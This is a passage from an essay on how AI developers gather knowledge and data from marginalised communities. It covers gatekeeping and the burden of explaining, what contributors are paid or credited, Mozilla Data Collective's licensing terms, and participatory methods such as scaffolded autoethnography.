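Clanchy finds the same arrangement in asylum courts and healthcare. Because they had once been married to men, some lesbian refugees struggled to convince American immigration judges that they were gay. In England, a trans person who wants hormones from the National Health Service must first convince two psychiatrically trained doctors that they need the hormones.

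Participation in AI can also work like this. Mod-Guide's contributors explained to researchers what was wrong with posts that others had dismissed. A community that wants a platform to protect it has to do roughly the same work, and it may still fail to persuade anyone.

The comparison has a limit, because the official in Wood's case already had the money and needed only a reason to release it. A developer that knows no Tamil slurs cannot filter them, however well-meaning it is. Some of the explaining is therefore part of making the product, and would be necessary even if the developer trusted the community completely. The objection is stronger when the developer knows enough to act but is waiting to be convinced. Once it learns that many Indigenous people in Bangladesh find "upojati" offensive, it can stop its model from using the word without also asking them to justify their feelings.

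### Ways around the gate

Spreading new concepts and educating hearers both fail when the hearer refuses to listen. Where possible, Clanchy would rather remove the need for the hearer to understand. One way is to end the requirement to convince a gatekeeper. Under an informed-consent model, for example, a trans patient who understood the treatment could choose it without persuading two doctors. Another way is to bypass the gatekeeper and get help elsewhere, as people do when a mutual aid group supports them through a bad month. Both can work against contributory injustice as well as hermeneutical injustice, because the outcome no longer depends on a particular person's willingness to understand.

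Developers could remove some barriers by letting people adjust their own filters without giving reasons, as Uli does with its personal word lists. This is easy to allow because each person's choice affects nobody else.

A rule for everybody is harder to set, because in a dispute like the one over "Upojati" and "Adivasi", a developer that acted on every unexplained demand would end up obeying whoever was loudest. Clanchy accepts that some gatekeeping is unavoidable, since courts cannot award compensation for sexual harassment to everyone who asks. But a developer could make explaining easier for communities by reading what they have already published before arranging another workshop. It could also ask outsiders who want to keep a disputed name for a community to justify keeping it.

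Clanchy also suggests that people explain themselves more easily to a gatekeeper from their own group, because the two share more concepts. This supports hiring reviewers from the community, though they would need to belong to the right part of it, as DeVito learned from the study of Hijra people.

Te Hiku Media is the clearest case of bypassing a gatekeeper. Its staff did not have to convince a technology company that spelling "whakamua" correctly mattered, but they did need government money, and funders can be gatekeepers too.

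The closest equivalent to a basic income would be long-term funding that a community could spend on a speech model, an archive or something non-technical. Somebody would still have to decide which groups received it, but a community would have to explain itself only once, when it applied, rather than each time it wanted a model to behave differently. For large groups with their own institutions, this seems a better use of public money than repeated consultations. It would help less with a small group's complaint about a commercial chatbot, because the group could not build a competitor and its members would keep using the chatbot.

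### What contributors received

STELA paid participants about $75 an hour, or $6,600 in total. The rate was good, but it covered only their time, so a participant whose remark became a rule received the same as one whose remarks the researchers did not use.

Uli paid its annotators per post, so someone who spent twice the expected time on each post would have earned half the expected hourly rate. Per-post pay gives people a reason to hurry, although the project had chosen these annotators because they would notice things that others miss. It also doesn't pay them for time spent recovering from what they have read.

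Uli's team also offered co-authorship, which answers the complaint about detachment better than money could. But people who work on online abuse may have good reasons not to publish their names, so contributors should be able to refuse credit, as one annotator did.

The feminicide workshops offered participants both acknowledgement and tiered pay. The tiers make sense because some people came to one workshop, while others went on to label fifteen articles on their own.

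Researchers can easily overestimate how much other people value credit. *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced* (van Iersel, Storbeck et al., 2026) describes a study of AI and public safety in Lombardijen, a district of Rotterdam where residents had grown tired of "drive-by" research, in which researchers collected data and left, often without residents ever seeing the results. Senior academics commonly advise making such participants co-authors. But the team's local contacts said that residents were often more interested in a free lunch, help with neighbourhood projects or some influence over city policy, and the team found that residents did appreciate these more. By contrast, many of Uli's annotators were researchers or campaigners, who could benefit from a publication. It is therefore safer to ask people what they want than to assume they want what academics want.

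None of these three AI projects led to a profitable product, so there was little income to share. The problem is different when a company can keep selling what somebody contributed. Interviewed in *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* (Cullen, 2026), Mozilla Data Collective founder EM Lewis-Jong gives the example of a student who sells an unlimited clone of their voice for a few hundred pounds. Platforms may then rent the voice to businesses on contracts worth hundreds of thousands or millions.

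### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective is a platform where dataset owners set the terms for using their data. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) reported at the platform's launch that owners could charge for their data or limit who uses it and for what purposes. By May 2026, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026), more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, including oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon. Owners can require people to apply for access and can review each applicant's intended use before approving the download.

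According to Digital Humanities Now's *Resource*, paid datasets launched on 30 July 2026. The dataset's owner keeps the whole licence fee, and the buyer pays the platform another 5% on top. This addresses misdirection more directly than an hourly wage does, because the owner can charge again for each new licence.

However, the owner is not necessarily the community. Pangeanic (2026), a language-data company and one of the first providers, reports that verified organisations can list datasets for sale. Karya, which also worked on Samiksha, is another early provider. The fee goes to the organisation that uploads the dataset, so what the speakers receive depends on their arrangements with that organisation. Lewis-Jong says the platform has rules on how data workers are paid and has turned down work that would have broken those rules.

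Enforcement is another weakness. Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), which predate the payment system, the licence is a contract between the owner and the user alone, and the owner has to act if the user breaks it. The platform may monitor users but has no duty to do so. A village language society might therefore have to find out that an AI company had misused its recordings and then sue the company. The Mozilla Foundation lists technical safeguards, such as watermarks and tags specific to each user, which could help to trace a leaked copy but would be less useful for proving what a company had done with the data inside its own systems.

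The same terms prohibited toxic or hateful content and personal data unless the platform approved an exception in writing. Most owners would welcome this, but a collection such as Uli's deliberately includes a lot of abuse, and its owners would have had to explain why they wanted to upload it. Even a platform meant to give communities control therefore restricts what they can upload, in this case for a good reason.

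### Willing contributors

Many people are glad to contribute. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that more than half a million people have taken part in Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech recordings. On Berenstain's account, someone who freely chooses to teach others about their oppression, even as a regular commitment, is not being exploited if they could have refused without suffering for it.

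But willingness depends on what people think they are contributing to. SiliconANGLE describes communities that gave data enthusiastically but, as generative AI spread, began to ask who benefited when a few opaque companies took in open datasets. Some still preferred open licences, while others wanted transparency, control or compensation. Lewis-Jong found a similar range among dataset owners, some of whom would give their data away in return for free use of the resulting model. No single payment scheme would satisfy all of them. If a volunteer agreed to read sentences aloud to help a small language get a dictation tool, that is poor evidence of what they would say about a commercial voice-cloning service. When the use changes that much, someone should ask them again, which is possible only if the project has kept some control over the recordings.

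Developers could avoid taking anything from marginalised communities by leaving them alone, but Van Iersel and colleagues concluded that doing this in Lombardijen risked reinforcing the neglect the district already suffered. Before collecting data, they tried to give something to the community by picking up litter, walking with the neighbourhood watch and baking cakes for local events. Although the research project was about AI, their final workshop was about rubbish and greenery, which residents had identified as important to feeling safe. They call their successes modest, and picking up litter would not compensate anyone for a product worth millions. Still, the residents had real influence over what the researchers worked on.

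Inclusion also has risks. Van Iersel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a news search for Moerwijk, another Dutch neighbourhood, returned stories about rats. The stories may well have been accurate, but such publicity adds to a district's bad reputation. A dataset about the abuse or crime that a community suffers could similarly worsen how a model portrays that community.

The harm of exclusion is a good reason for a developer to invite people to contribute, but a poor reason for them to accept whatever terms the developer offers. A company that warns a language community that its model will handle their language badly unless they contribute is describing a harm that its own product would cause. Using that harm to bargain for free data is what Radi calls extortion, even if the warning is true.

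### Letting participants do the analysis

A community that received better pay and credit would still be supplying material for other people to interpret. Ajmani and colleagues address this with the principle of epistemic autonomy, which they define as a person's ability to govern how they know themselves and how the world knows them. They want researchers to begin with a community's most marginalised members and to stop presenting themselves as neutral.

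One of their methods is scaffolded autoethnography. In autoethnography, researchers study their own experience. In the scaffolded version, they teach participants to do so:

1. The researchers write a short guide that explains the project's aim and the method. It contains prompts, which participants may ignore.
2. Each participant writes an account of their own experience.
3. The participants read the accounts together, discuss what is important in each, and sort their observations into groups. The researchers take notes and keep the discussion going. Participants also check the final manuscript.

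An AI project could use this method to write an annotation guideline. Activists would describe abuse they had received and sort the descriptions into labels, and engineers would receive each label together with the accounts that explain it. Participants would not have to agree on everything, since the method is meant to bring out contradictions as well as common themes. For people who cannot safely meet, Ajmani and colleagues suggest private online groups, with researchers returning repeatedly to share their interpretations.

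Neither method settles whose view should prevail when participants disagree and a classifier needs one answer. DeVito dealt with this in a study of dating apps for lesbians by announcing in advance that design decisions would put the needs of trans women, and especially Black trans women, first. She had expected some cisgender women to object, but none did. Such a rule lets people see the choice before they spend time on the project, though in this case a researcher still made it.

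These methods require a lot of work from participants. Ajmani and colleagues cite earlier findings that participatory design can burden minority groups with educating privileged researchers, and their own version adds training, writing, analysis and several rounds of checking. A company that adopted it would need to pay participants for this work at roughly a researcher's rate, because they would be doing much of a researcher's job.
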